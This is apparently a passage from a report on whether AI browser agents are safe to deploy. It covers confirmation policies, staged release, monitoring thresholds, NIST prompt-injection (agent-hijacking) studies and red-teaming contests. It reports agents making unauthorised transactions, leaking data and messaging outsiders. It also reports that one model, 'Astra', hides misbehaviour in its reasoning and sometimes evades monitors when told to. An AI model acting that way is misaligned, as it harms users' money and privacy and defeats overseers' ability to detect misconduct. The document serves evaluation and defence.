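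A confirmation policy tells the agent when it must ask the user before acting. OpenAI's tests of newer models on deliberately tricky tasks show which harms this policy reduces.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
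| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

(OpenAI's launch page has 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra, presumably from another version of the test.)

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths but its data leaks by little more than a third, and it didn't reduce Astra's leaks. A likely reason is that an agent can easily recognise a "Pay" button as a point where it should ask, whereas a leak may happen through an ordinary-looking click. A buyer who worries mainly about privacy should therefore focus more on limiting what the agent can see.

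Operator had a watch mode for sites where a mistake could do more damage. It paused the agent when the user stopped watching, but a user who was watching could still miss a mistake.

### Staged release and conditions for withdrawal

A staged release gives the agent to a few users first and to more as evidence accumulates. Suppose 1,000 pilot users each give the agent 100 tasks, and one task in 1,000 leads to a hostile page. The agent would then encounter about 100 hostile pages. At the 11.2% attack success rate from Anthropic's 2025 pilot, about 11 attacks would succeed. At 0.3%, there is only a one-in-four chance that any would. A pilot can therefore reveal that an agent is dangerous, but a pilot with no successful attacks doesn't show that the agent is safe enough for millions of people.

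Each rollout stage also has to last long enough to reveal problems. Claude in Chrome spent about three months with its first 1,000 users. By contrast, Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* reports that ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's newer agent, started with Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers and was due to reach Plus and Business customers over the following days. A stage that short is enough to find crashes, but hardly enough to find a leak that users notice weeks later.

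A company can monitor an agent for harm after release and decide in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the agent. Suppose it accepts three successful attacks per million tasks and will suspend the agent if it confirms eight. If the true rate is three per million, it has about a 1% chance of suspending the agent needlessly over a million tasks. If the true rate is 38 per million and the company detects every attack, it will reach eight after roughly 210,000 tasks. But if it detects only one attack in five, it has only an even chance of reaching eight within the million. Because the rule depends on detection, the company should test its monitor by planting attacks of its own.

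Monitoring is getting harder in one respect. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for customers, but found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' did. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Pan and colleagues recommend recording all of this in a "reliability case" that lists the conditions of use, the measurements, the test evidence and the changes that would make the evidence out of date. For the shopping agent, it might state that the results cover orders under $200 from 50 approved shops, and expire when the model changes or a shop redesigns its checkout. Few users would read it, but it would stop the company from quietly applying a result to purchases it never tested.

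### Official guidance

In the United States, most official advice on testing agents comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In an early study of prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking, NIST tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplace, travel, messaging and banking environments. Based on that study, NIST recommends that evaluators keep adapting the attacks, report results for each kind of harmful task as well as the average, and let attackers try more than once. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, repeated attempts raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%.

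A later contest supports the advice on adapting attacks. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on weaker models seldom worked on the most resistant. A test built from attacks on last year's weaker models will therefore tend to make this year's models look more secure than they are, which fits what happened to Anthropic's retired test.

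More guidance is coming. In January 2026, CAISI published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents, partly to help it write technical guidelines. Pan and colleagues describe a NIST draft called TEVV-Athlon, which divides an evaluation into four stages: stating the objectives, building tests for the particular context, taking the measurements, and questioning the resulting evidence. This guidance explains how to test an agent but leaves the deployer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

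### Are browser agents ready for general use?

The main argument for release is that the best products have improved so much. Attacks that would have succeeded one time in six against Claude in Chrome in late 2025 now almost never succeed. Astra does harm far less often than Sol, even in tasks designed to make it fail. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams. People still fall for those, but few would conclude that nobody should shop online. Anthropic adds that agents can use many workplace systems, such as old supplier portals, only through their graphical interface.

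Critics reply that the defences have not faced enough independent attack. When Atlas came out, the programmer Simon Willison called the risks "insurmountably high" and said he would not trust any such product until security researchers had attacked it thoroughly. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported that a user had manipulated the agent through the clipboard. In December, Fortune (2025) cited research in which Brave, a rival browser maker, warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable. Researchers have since attacked the underlying models very hard but have tested the finished products much less, and the extension flaw reported in July was in one of those products.

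Published results also cover only part of the market. PPC Land cites data from the security company HUMAN showing that Comet accounted for about 47% of measured web traffic from agents in May 2026, and Atlas for 20.3%. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no published safety evaluations of Comet, and good results for Claude are no reason to trust Comet.

Anthropic describes the extension as generally available, but its safety guide strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. The guide also says that users remain responsible for any purchases and messages. This advice still allows tasks such as researching dishwasher pumps and filling in routine forms. However, someone who reads only the announcement may let Claude work unsupervised in an inbox that holds their bank statements.

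The two sides disagree mainly about which uses count as general, and less about the measurements. The evidence for the best products is already fairly good when the agent works on a few trusted sites, has no access to sensitive accounts, and leaves payment to a person. For unattended work with access to someone's email and money, a developer would also need to know how often real users encounter attacks, and to have outsiders test the finished product with methods its own staff had not thought of.
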